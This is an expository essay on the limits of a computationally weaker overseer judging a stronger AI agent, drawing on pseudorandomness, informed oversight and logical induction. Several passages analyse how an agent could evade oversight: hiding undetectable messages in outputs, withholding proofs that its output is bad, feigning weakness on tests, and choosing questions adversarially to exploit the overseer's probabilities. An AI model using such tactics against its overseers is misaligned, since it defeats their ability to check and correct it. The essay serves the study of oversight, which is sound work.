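# What a computationally bounded overseer can justifiably believe about a stronger agent

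## The overseer's problem and the concepts it needs

An overseer is a party that has to form beliefs about another party, the agent, with less computation than the agent has. The overseer might be a person, a review board or a small, well-understood program. The agent might be an AI system whose answers the overseer has to accept, reject or reward. Often both have the same data but differ in how much they can work out from it. For example, an AI system that defends a company's network reads the same traffic logs as the engineer who supervises it. If the system blocks a connection because of a pattern spread across ten million log lines, the engineer has those lines too but no realistic way to find the pattern. The problem is to say what the engineer can justifiably believe without redoing the system's work.

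Several fields older than modern AI are relevant to the overseer's problem. Cryptography relies on eavesdroppers lacking the computing power to decode a message, even when they can see all of the encrypted text. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have asked since the 1980s how a weak party can check the claims of a strong one. Since at least I. J. Good's work in 1950, statisticians and philosophers have worried about reasoners who cannot see everything that follows from what they know.

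*Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) uses a coin toss to show the difference between having information and being able to compute with it. Alice flips a fair coin, and Bob guesses the result before it lands. If he guesses before the flip, he wins half the time. If he guesses while the coin is in the air, its motion already determines the result, but he still wins half the time because he has no accurate measurements. Instruments that record the motion exactly don't help him, because he can't do the calculations before the coin lands. He might start to win more often only if the instruments feed a computer fast enough to solve the equations of motion in time. Since the recordings are the same with or without the computer, whether the coin is random for Bob depends on what he can compute. An overseer is in the position of Bob with the instruments but no computer.

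### Empirical and logical uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that the onlooker knows. The onlooker can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. First, the input may have come from a coin toss that the onlooker did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and thinking cannot remove it without someone looking at the coin. Second, the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the onlooker has not worked out. This is logical uncertainty, which concerns what a fully specified computation or a set of axioms implies. The onlooker could remove it by thinking alone, and observing the world would not help.

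Most practical situations mix the two. But if the overseer and the agent have the same data, they have the same empirical uncertainty about whatever the data describe, and anything further the agent has validly deduced follows from information the overseer already has. Likewise, if the overseer has the agent's code, the agent's next action is the output of a known computation that the overseer lacks the computing power to run.

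Ordinary probability theory has no room for this kind of doubt. One of its rules is that if $A$ implies $B$, then $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, it follows from arithmetic, and so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it in the logician's sense. Therefore

$$\Pr(\varphi) \ge \Pr(1+1=2) = 1.$$

If $\varphi$ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives $\Pr(\varphi) = 0$. So one of the ten possible claims about that digit must get probability 1, and the other nine must get probability 0. Before computing anything, a person who gives each claim 10% breaks the rules, even though this seems the only sensible thing to do.

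The hidden premise is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. The standard logic of knowledge has the same defect. It defines knowing a fact as the fact holding in every world the person considers possible. Since a theorem holds in every world, this definition implies that everyone knows every theorem, and that anyone who knows a large number also knows its prime factors.

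The statistician Leonard Savage noted that someone betting on a remote digit of π must first compute the digit to comply fully with his theory of personal probability, even if the computing costs more than the prize. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking called this problem entirely general. It makes the theory unusable for oversight, because an overseer that met its standard would already have drawn every conclusion the agent could draw from their shared data, and so would not need the agent.

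Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what each possible game would do when he presses a button. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and is too small to store an accurate model of it. Theories of ideal rationality mostly describe agents like Alexei. Emmy's problem gets harder when she builds a successor more intelligent than herself. She decides what to build, which in one sense gives her all the power, but in another sense the successor has it because it can think of things she cannot.

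An obvious repair is to enforce the rule $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$ only once somebody has proved that $A$ implies $B$. Garrabrant and colleagues credit versions of this repair to Hacking and to Paul Christiano, but point out that it leaves open which probabilities to assign before anyone has found a proof. Some choices are clearly better than others. For example, a reasoner who cannot run a program on the input 7 can still see that it will not return both 0 and 1, and should give the two possibilities probabilities that sum to at most 1. Garrabrant and colleagues propose the logical induction criterion as a standard for these choices. It roughly forbids probabilities that some fast betting strategy could exploit without limit.

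### What a limited observer can tell apart

Complexity theory comes at limited reasoners from another side and asks which tests they can afford. A distinguisher is a test with a stated computing budget that receives a sample from one of two sources and answers yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it says yes on each source. For a distinguisher $D$ and sources $X$ and $Y$,

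$$\text{advantage of } D = \bigl|\Pr[D(X)=1]-\Pr[D(Y)=1]\bigr|.$$

The advantage ranges from 0, where the test's verdict gives no information about the sample's source, to 1, where the verdict always identifies it correctly.

The lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 4108 / SEC 5101* (2026), a cryptography course, work through some small examples. One device produces 8-bit strings at random, except that the second bit is always 0. A distinguisher that accepts any string whose second bit is 0 accepts every string from the device and half of all truly random strings, so its advantage is 1/2. With twenty strings, the advantage rises to $1 - 2^{-20}$, or about 0.999999. The advantage also grows with more strings when the irregularity is fainter. A second device is biased towards strings in which at least two of the first, third and sixth bits are 1, and a simple count of ones has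 an advantage of about 0.215 on one string, 0.751 on twenty and 0.998 on two hundred.

In the device most instructive for an overseer, the second, third and sixth bits always add up to an even number, but no single bit is biased and no two bits are correlated. Someone who checked every bit and every pair would judge the output random, while a test of that one sum has advantage 1/2. Goldreich warns on similar grounds against number generators supported only by the particular statistical tests they have passed, since those results don't show that a generator will pass the next test or be suitable for the next use.

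The remedy is to define the property over all tests within the budget. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every distinguisher within the budget has negligible advantage on them. In the usual version the budget is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length $n$. The sources produce longer samples as $n$ grows, and for every such distinguisher $D$, every positive polynomial $p$ and all sufficiently large $n$,

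$$\bigl|\Pr[D(X_n)=1]-\Pr[D(Y_n)=1]\bigr| < \frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

"Negligible" means eventually smaller than one over any polynomial. If an event has negligible probability in one experiment, the probability that it occurs at all in a polynomial number of repetitions is also negligible, so repeating the experiment within the overseer's budget does not help. A version of indistinguishability with explicit numbers suits an overseer whose machine is known. Two sources are $\varepsilon$-indistinguishable by circuits of size $S$ if every circuit with at most $S$ components has an advantage below $\varepsilon$ in telling them apart.

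A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a random one. Its output cannot be truly random, because there are too few seeds. A generator that turns 3 bits into 4 has at most 8 possible outputs among the 16 strings of length 4, so a distinguisher that lists those outputs and accepts only strings on the list has an advantage of at least 1/2. In general, with $k$ bits of seed and $m$ bits of output, the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a complexity course, gives the advantage of this brute-force test as at least $1 - 2^{k-m}$. The test has to search through $2^k$ seeds, which is trivial for 3 bits but out of reach for anybody at the 1,024 bits common in practice. The generator's output distribution is therefore far from uniform, but a distinguisher with too small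 a computational budget cannot detect the difference, so pseudorandomness is always relative to that budget.

Nobody has proved that efficient pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on a typical input. Proving that some function is one-way would also prove that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, though it remains unproven.

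The conjecture matters less, though, for an overseer facing a much stronger agent. Goldreich notes that if the generator may use vastly more computation than the distinguishers, outputs that fool all of them can be proved to exist without any unproved assumption. The conjecture is needed for generators that run fast and still fool tests that use more computation than they do. A bounded overseer therefore has to reckon with sources it cannot tell from random, whether or not P equals NP.

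### The informed oversight problem

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated the overseer's problem precisely and called it "informed oversight". The agent produces an output and the overseer gives it a reward. The agent may know something that determines whether the output is good but that the overseer cannot see. The Arbital article *Informed oversight* gives the example of an overseer that wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages encoded in them. Because it cannot detect the messages, it must give the same reward to pictures with and without them. This overseer is smarter than the agent and still fails, because the agent had thoughts while making the picture that the overseer never had, so a weaker overseer is unlikely to do better.

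We can illustrate this by counting queries to an oracle, a black box that answers each query in one step. Let $O$ be an oracle that maps each string of $n$ bits to a different string of $n$ bits and otherwise follows no pattern. The agent picks an input $x$ at random, makes one query and gives the overseer $y = O(x)$. Suppose, as in one of Arbital's examples, that $y$ is good if $x$ begins with 111. The agent knows $x$, so it knows whether $y$ is good. The overseer has only $y$ but can query the same oracle. Since only one input produces $y$, an overseer with unlimited queries could find $x$ and check whether it begins with 111.

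Its only method is to try inputs until one of them returns $y$. The first try succeeds with probability $1/2^n$. After each miss one candidate drops out and the rest remain equally likely, so the probability that $q$ different queries all miss is

$$\frac{2^n-1}{2^n}\cdot\frac{2^n-2}{2^n-1}\cdots\frac{2^n-q}{2^n-q+1} = 1-\frac{q}{2^n},$$

and the probability of finding $x$ is $q/2^n$. For $n = 60$ there are about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ inputs. A billion queries find the right one with probability $8.7 \times 10^{-10}$, which is less than one in a billion. The overseer can do slightly better at the narrower job of recognising good outputs if it tries only inputs that begin with 111. That gives it a distinguisher between good and bad outputs with advantage $8q/2^n$, or about seven in a billion.

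An overseer making a billion queries a second would need about eighteen years to have an even chance of finding $x$. If the strings were 100 bits long, it would need about twenty trillion years, while the agent would still need only one query. Oracles are attractive because such calculations are exact and rest on no conjecture. But they treat $O$ as a black box, and real functions have code. Arbital suggests using SHA-256, a widely used scrambling function, as $O$, and someone who studies the code of such a function might find a shortcut that no black box would offer.

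In this version, the agent can reveal $x$, and the overseer can check it with one query. Arbital's next example removes this solution by reversing the rule, so that a string is good if it does not equal $O(111x)$ for any short $x$. An honest agent draws a long string at random and has nothing to reveal. A dishonest agent picks a short secret $x$ and hands over $O(111x)$, which amounts to running a pseudorandom generator with $x$ as its seed. A comment beneath the Arbital article points out that there is a short proof that a bad string is bad, but no short proof that a good string is good. Only the dishonest agent holds the proof that its string is bad, and it has an incentive to withhold it. The comment adds that in realistic cases there will be many arguments on both sides, and the difficulty becomes how to elicit the negative ones.

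A bare yes or no from the agent is no easier to judge. Let $f(x)$ be the right answer to question $x$, and suppose the overseer has a test that can tell questions paired with right answers from questions paired with coin flips, with advantage $\varepsilon$. A lemma of Andrew Yao's, proved in the University of Ottawa complexity notes, turns that test into a way of answering the questions. The overseer runs the test on the question with "no" attached, then with "yes" attached. If the test accepts exactly one, the overseer gives that answer, and otherwise it flips a coin. This method is right with probability at least $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and takes about twice as much computation as the test. So an overseer that cannot beat chance at answering the questions cannot tell the agent's correct answers from coin flips either. It needs something besides the answer, such as an argument, a rival's objection,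 a track record or a view of how the agent reached the answer.

William Saunders proposed using the agent's incentives instead, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. Suppose the overseer's search exposes a forbidden output with some tiny probability $p$, and the agent gains $g$ from producing one. A penalty larger than $g/p$ makes the expected gain negative, so an agent that maximises expected reward will avoid any output it knows to be forbidden. But if $p$ is one in a billion, the penalty must exceed a billion times the gain, and a training run of a few million outputs would almost certainly end without the agent ever being punished and learning from it. The overseer's confidence in any particular output then depends entirely on its theory of how the agent responds to a penalty that has never been applied.

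Arbital discusses letting the overseer watch the agent's thought process as well as its output. This would close the gap in principle, but the overseer would need to understand something of how the agent's mind works. A solution that assumes little about this would be preferable, according to Arbital.

### Calibration, and guarantees on average or in every case

In the oracle example, an overseer that has used up its queries without success should give each output a one in eight probability of being good, since one input in eight begins with 111. Over many outputs, about one in eight will be good, so the overseer is calibrated, meaning that claims it gives probability $p$ are true in a fraction $p$ of cases. A forecaster whose 30% claims come true 80% of the time is not calibrated.

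Calibration is useful but easy to overrate, because a predictor can be calibrated without being able to tell outputs apart. The overseer's figure is accurate for the whole collection, but it doesn't help in choosing between two outputs. The agent, which assigns 0 or 1 to each output and is always right, is also calibrated. Later refinements such as outcome indistinguishability are stricter and require that no test within a given compute limit can tell a predictor's simulated outcomes from real ones.

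Guarantees also differ in the inputs they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, including one chosen by an adversary. An average-case guarantee holds for inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, but may fail on a small share of them. Hardness can also be worst-case or average-case. According to the University of Ottawa complexity notes, NP-completeness, the usual evidence that a problem is hard, concerns only worst-case inputs, so typical instances might still be easy. A pseudorandom generator requires average-case hardness because it has to withstand tests on a random seed.

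An agent might behave well on every 60-bit input except one. A billion random tests will hit the exception with probability $10^9/2^{60}$, the same figure as before. The average-case statement "It fails on fewer than one input in $10^{18}$" is then true, but it offers no protection if someone knows the exception and chooses to send it. The overseer also cannot establish that statement by sampling. At the usual 95% confidence level, a billion clean tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below about three in a billion, which leaves room for more than three billion bad inputs among the $2^{60}$.

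### Four things an overseer may want to believe

The narrowest belief is that *this answer is right*, which concerns a single claim. The overseer doesn't need to trust the agent if the claim comes with evidence that takes little computation to check, as when the agent reveals $x$ to support its claim about $y$. When the agent has no such evidence, as with the string that is good because it contains no secret, the overseer needs another way to justify the belief.

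A broader belief is that *the agent's estimates deserve trust*. An overseer wants this belief when it will have to act on many of the agent's probabilities and check few of them. The evidence for it is about the agent, such as a good record on questions the overseer could settle. But the agent is most useful on questions the overseer cannot settle, and good calibration on the questions it can settle does not by itself show that the agent is well calibrated on the rest. An overseer that defers to the agent also needs grounds for thinking that the agent reports what it believes.

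Another belief is that *behaviour on unseen inputs is acceptable*, which a company needs before it releases a system to the public. This belief covers every input the system could receive, most of which nobody will ever run. Sampling supports a belief about average behaviour on inputs like those tested. If the inputs may come from an adversary, or from circumstances unlike the tests, the overseer needs either a worst-case argument or some knowledge of the agent's internal workings that random testing does not supply.

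The last belief is that *the agent cannot do X*, where X might be forging a signature, finding $x$ from somebody else's $y$, or recognising when it is being tested. One success refutes this belief. Repeated failures support it only to the extent that the agent was trying, and an agent that has something to gain by seeming weak may not have been. In the oracle setting, a limit on the agent's queries is enough to prove the belief, by the same query-counting argument that was applied to the overseer. When an actual function replaces the oracle, nobody has such a proof, because it would also settle P versus NP. The overseer therefore has to assume a limit on what the agent can do, even though the agent can compute more than the overseer can.

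## Probabilities for facts one cannot compute: logical induction

An overseer that wants to put a probability on a distant digit of π needs a standard of good judgement that it can meet without computing the digit. Under the classical standard, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued for around 1930, a person's probabilities are defective if a bookmaker can use them to build a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person considers fair but loses on however things turn out. This is too strict for a limited reasoner. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. If the digit is a 7 and the reasoner gives that a probability of 10%, the bookmaker can pay the reasoner ten cents for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookmaker but limit its computing power.

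### The criterion

Logical induction models reasoning as a market that runs forever, one day at a time. A slow deductive process publishes a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list on day $n$ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Each day the reasoner sets a price between zero and one dollar on every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. $P_n(\varphi)$ denotes the price of sentence $\varphi$ on day $n$.

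A trader is a program that bets against these prices. On day $n$ it has time polynomial in $n$ to output a strategy, which is a formula that turns the prices so far into orders to buy or sell shares. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in the order. If the prices of $\varphi$ and not-$\varphi$ add up to 80 cents, for example, a trader can make a sure profit by buying one share of each, because the pair is worth a dollar whether or not $\varphi$ is true.

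Many shares will not pay out for a long time, and some never will, so the market needs a way to value a trader's holdings in the meantime. It uses plausible worlds. A plausible world on day $n$ is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything published so far. If $T_i$ stands for what the trader bought and sold on day $i$, including the cash, and $W(T_i)$ for its value in world $W$, then the trader exploits the market if the set

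$$\bigl\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\,\bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed sum, and there is no limit to what it may gain.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader's largest possible loss is $9.50, on day 19, when it has bought 19 shares that might still be worthless. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead in every plausible world, and its profit keeps growing. By contrast, a trader that stakes $10, then $100, then $1,000, and so on does not count as an exploiter even if every batch pays off, because its possible losses are unbounded.

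A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A reasoner whose prices form such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The proof gives an explicit algorithm, which starts by listing all possible traders, pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that fails to produce a valid strategy within its limit makes no trade that day. The algorithm then makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget $b$, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than $b$ in some plausible world. It merges the copies into a single "trading firm", giving weight $2^{-k-b}$ to the copy of trader number $k$ with budget $b$. Only the first $n$ traders take part on day $n$, which keeps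 the work finite.

The market now has just one customer to guard against. The algorithm looks for prices $V$ at which, for every sentence $\varphi$ that the firm trades,

$$V(\varphi)=\max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi)+T(\varphi))\bigr),$$

where $T(\varphi)$ is the number of shares that the firm would buy at those prices, with sales counted as negative. If the firm buys any shares in $\varphi$, the equation can hold only when the price is already one dollar. If it sells any, the price must be zero. Nobody makes money by buying at a dollar or selling at zero, so the firm cannot profit in any world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided that the orders vary continuously with the prices.

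Traders must use continuous strategies so that stable prices exist. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was not, no price would be stable. With continuous orders, a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches for rational prices close enough that the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, and therefore less than one dollar in total. If some trader exploited the market, the firm would own a fixed share of that trader's unlimited gains, while its other copies of traders could together lose at most two dollars. The firm's gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the one-dollar limit, so no trader exploits the market.

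### Patterns learned before the proofs arrive

Any algorithm that meets the criterion has several properties. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limits obey the ordinary laws of probability, with every theorem at 1. A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later prices.

A computable reasoner cannot have fully coherent probabilities from the start. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies a standard framework that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and shows that no formula of arithmetic can even define such probabilities. The sentences with probability 1 would be exactly the true ones, and Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula picks those out. Under a weaker requirement that refers to what the axioms prove, the probabilities are definable but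 still uncomputable, and a computable reasoner can approach them only in the limit.

For an overseer, the limit matters less than what the prices do before a proof arrives. Provability induction, the simplest result of this kind, concerns a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ that is efficiently computable, meaning that some program can write down $\varphi_n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The proofs may be as long as one likes. Under these conditions,

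$$P_n(\varphi_n)\to 1 .$$

To see why, imagine a trader that buys one share of $\varphi_n$ whenever its price on day $n$ is below, say, 95 cents, then waits for $\varphi_n$ to be proved before buying again. It never has more than a dollar at risk, and it earns at least five cents each round. If the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ were below 95 cents for infinitely many $n$, the trader would exploit the market.

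Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced brilliant formulas, often without proofs, working with G. H. Hardy, who insisted on rigour. The sequence of theorems corresponds to Ramanujan's claims, the deductive process to Hardy's slow verification, and the prices to Hardy's beliefs. After Hardy has confirmed enough claims, he begins to trust new ones, even as their proofs move further out of his reach.

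The same holds for programs that are too slow to run. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and its running time grows extremely fast with its input. The sentence "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and running the program would prove it. The probability the inductor assigns to this sentence on day $n$ therefore approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even though the run would finish long after day $n$. The probabilities of the three separate outputs also come to sum to 1. More generally, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven related ones are true, the seven probabilities will approach a sum of three, even while the inductor cannot tell which three are true.

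Unlike a powerful AI system's claims, Ramanujan's claims in the theorem come from a polynomial-time procedure that the traders can run themselves. So although the theorem seems to offer what an overseer needs, a way to move from claims it has checked to claims it cannot check, it may not apply to such a system.

### Distant digits of π

Provability induction does not help with questions whose answers follow no pattern that the traders can find. A sensible reasoner relies on frequencies instead, and the theory makes this precise with its own definition of pseudorandomness.

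A weighting is a sequence of numbers $w_1, w_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. If all the numbers are 0 or 1, it simply picks out an infinite subsequence. Let $\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi)$ be 1 if $\varphi$ is provable and 0 if it is not. A sequence of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute, is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ over a set of weightings if, for every weighting in the set,

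$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}=p .$$

So no weighting in the set can pick out a part of the sequence that is true more often or less often than the rest. The weightings play the same role as distinguishers in the definition of computational indistinguishability, and what the definition requires again depends on which ones it allows. Here the set contains the weightings generable from the market, those for which a polynomial-time program can write $w_n$ as a continuous formula in the prices up to day $n$. One such weighting picks out the days when the price of $\varphi_n$ is above 50 cents.

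If an efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\varphi_n$ is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ over all generable weightings, then the price $P_n(\varphi_n)$ converges to $p$. If the price instead kept falling below $p-\varepsilon$, a trader could buy on those days, holding at most one unsettled share at a time. Its purchases would form a generable weighting, so in the long run a fraction $p$ of its shares would pay out. It would earn at least $\varepsilon$ per share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit.

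Let $\psi_m$ be the sentence that the $\mathrm{Ack}(m,m)$th digit of π is a 7, where $\mathrm{Ack}$ is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Nobody will compute these digits except for the smallest $m$. If there is no efficient way to predict them, the probability a logical inductor assigns to $\psi_m$ on day $m$ tends to 1/10. That condition is an assumption. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, knew of no proof that one can or cannot guess the $n$th digit of π better than chance in fewer than about $n$ steps.

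### Good beliefs that look badly calibrated

Calibration is not a reliable way to recognise a good reasoner on a sequence that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed and called "clusters". The first sentence states that digit $\mathrm{Ack}(1,1)$ of π is even. The next ten state that digit $\mathrm{Ack}(2,2)$ is even, the next hundred that digit $\mathrm{Ack}(3,3)$ is even, and so on, with each cluster ten times the size of the last. The sentences in a cluster are all true or all false, and nobody can work out which before the cluster is over, so the right probability for each sentence is 50%.

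At the end of any cluster, that cluster makes up just over 90% of all the sentences so far, so either more than 90% of the sentences are true or fewer than 10% are. A reasoner that has said 50% every time therefore looks badly calibrated at the end of every cluster. A longer record does not help, because the fraction of true sentences keeps swinging back and forth forever. An overseer that graded agents by their calibration charts would mark down the agent with the best available beliefs. A reasoner can also make its chart look better than it should by giving 80% to some claims it is sure of, which raises the success rate of its 80% claims.

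The calibration that a logical inductor does have allows such swings. Suppose the axioms settle every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence, and $P_n(\varphi_n)$ lies between $a$ and $b$ on infinitely many days. Recurring calibration means that if the fraction of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between $a$ and $b$. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. The exact statement counts days fractionally when the probability is near $a$ or $b$, so that a day's weight varies continuously with the probability. On clusters, the inductor is calibrated when the fraction of true sentences crosses 50%.

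A stronger result is available where the reasoner finds out how it did. Define the bias along a weighting as

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\bigl(P_i(\varphi_i)-\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)\bigr)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}.$$

For every generable weighting, the bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. By the theorem of unbiasedness from feedback, the bias converges to zero if the weighting selects days far enough apart that a polynomial-time program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up. To get this guarantee on clusters, the reasoner would have to wait for someone to compute the digit behind one cluster before counting a forecast about another.

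Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price still tends to 50 cents on clusters. They use a broader definition of pseudorandomness, which tests the frequency of truth only along weightings whose total weight between a forecast and its settlement is limited. No such weighting can concentrate on a single cluster, so the swings disappear.

### When the agent chooses the questions

All these guarantees protect the reasoner only against traders weaker than itself, because the algorithm has to run the traders to set its prices. But an overseer faces an agent stronger than itself, and the guarantees can fail when that agent chooses which digits to ask about.

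Suppose the sentences $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$ concern digits that the agent can compute and the overseer's traders cannot predict, and that they are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10. The overseer's price for each tends to 10 cents. The agent computes the digits in order, about ten for every 7 it finds, and asks only about the sevens. Let $w_m=1$ if the agent asks about $\psi_m$ and 0 otherwise. Every sentence it asks about is true, so the bias along this weighting tends to

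$$0.1-1=-0.9 .$$

The overseer's 10% is wrong every time. If the overseer sold the agent one share per question for 10 cents, it would lose about 90 cents on each.

This does not contradict any theorem, because over all the digits 10% is still the right frequency. The guarantee of unbiasedness requires a weighting that is generable from the market, and the agent's selection rule is not. If it were, the bias would have to return close to zero infinitely often, but it stays near −0.9. Unbiasedness from feedback also requires a generable weighting, so the guarantee would not apply even if the overseer verified each digit before the agent asked the next question.

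We can also treat the sentences the agent asks about as a sequence, with $\varphi_n$ as the $n$th. They are all theorems, so if a polynomial-time program could generate the sequence, provability induction would push the price to 1. The overseer stays at 10% only because no such program exists. Traders could predict a weak agent's questions and correct the price, but a strong agent's questions need not be predictable to them.

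The same problem arises outside mathematics. Suppose one in a thousand of the connections a company's computers could open would leak data, and the engineer cannot tell which. If a security system asks permission to open connections it has chosen itself, the engineer can no longer assume that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking.

A partial remedy is to price a different sentence. Suppose the overseer has the agent's code, a program $A$ that outputs a digit position on input $n$. The sentence "the digit of π at position $A(n)$ is a 7" is quick to write down even if $A(n)$ takes very long to compute. If the agent always picks sevens, these sentences form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and their price tends to 1. The inductor can then be nearly certain that the agent's next digit will be a 7 and still give 10% to the sentence that identifies the same digit by its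 position number, because it cannot work out that the two sentences are about the same digit. The overseer learns this from the agent's question, but the traders' only inputs are the day number and the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that one could feed observations such as webcam images into the market alongside theorems, but they don't develop the idea.

Until the market can process the questions, an overseer does better to use the frequency of 7s among the digits this agent picks than their frequency among all digits of π. This works only if the agent sticks to a pattern. An agent with enough computing power can run the overseer's own algorithm, look up the price of "the digit at position $A(n)$ is a 7", and pick a position with a 7 exactly when the price is below 50 cents. The sentence is then like the self-referring sentence that made continuity necessary, which is true if and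 only if its price is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such sentences tends to 50 cents. No polynomial-time trader can profit from this, but the agent can make about 50 cents a day because it knows whether each price is above or below 50 cents.

### Convergence and running time

The criterion concerns only what happens in the long run. If someone sets all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, and the same is true if they corrupt its prices on any finite number of days. We therefore can't infer anything about an overseer's probabilities today from the fact that its method meets the criterion.

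An overseer also has no general way to compute how long to wait before a theorem's price becomes reliable. Suppose a computable function took any sentence $\varphi$ and margin $\varepsilon$ and returned a day after which, if $\varphi$ is a theorem, its price stays above $1-\varepsilon$. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof. The other looks for a margin $\varepsilon$ and a day later than the one the function returns on which the price is at or below $1-\varepsilon$, which would show that the sentence is not a theorem. One of the searches must succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence always settles below 1. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for a theory as rich as arithmetic, so the function cannot exist. Particular sequences may still converge quickly.

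Convergence rates are better understood for Ray Solomonoff's older, idealised predictor, which forecasts a string of bits by weighting every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. If a program of $k$ bits generates the whole string, the predictor's shortfalls from full confidence in the bits that occur add up to at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant, or about 693 plus a constant for a 1,000-bit program. Earlier work had established that when a computable pattern fixes only some of the bits, as when every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, the predictor comes to expect the fixed bits. That work relied on an unpublished proof and gave no rate. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) proves upper bounds on the rate. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, however. A logical inductor's limiting prices give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction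 of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it, and give some strings far more, but this does not turn a bound on the predictor's errors into a bound on the inductor's day-by-day prices.

The published algorithm is extremely slow. Each day it tries possible price lists one by one and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded. Forty sentences already give about 1.1 trillion combinations per list. Garrabrant and colleagues never intended the algorithm for practical use. A smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time, would give a faster inductor that detects fewer patterns. A theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators does without the sequence of days and measures average error over random questions.

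Even a fast version of logical induction would give the overseer probabilities without reasons. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that how their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

### Learning from payoffs

Logical inductors assign probabilities but don't make decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues adapted the idea to a decision-maker that, in each round, picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The decision-maker considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within some time limit. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for every round.

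A boundedly rational inductive agent is a decision-maker that meets two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis promises more than the decision-maker's own estimate infinitely often, the decision-maker must have evidence for rejecting it. To get that evidence it must follow the hypothesis's recommendation in a set $M$ of test rounds. The hypothesis's record by round $T$ is

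$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(\text{reward in round }t-\text{promised reward in round }t),$$

and this must sink towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the decision-maker rejects the hypothesis.

In each round, a decision-maker chooses between a known sum $x_t$ and a bet that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly $x_t$. The sum always pays what was promised, so the decision-maker can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the digits are unpredictable, this hypothesis's record in testing rises, so the decision-maker's estimates must also be at least 1/2 in the limit. Since the decision-maker may not overestimate, it must earn the larger of $x_t$ and 1/2 on average. Without predicting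 the digits, it can do this only by taking the bet when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the known sum when $x_t$ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

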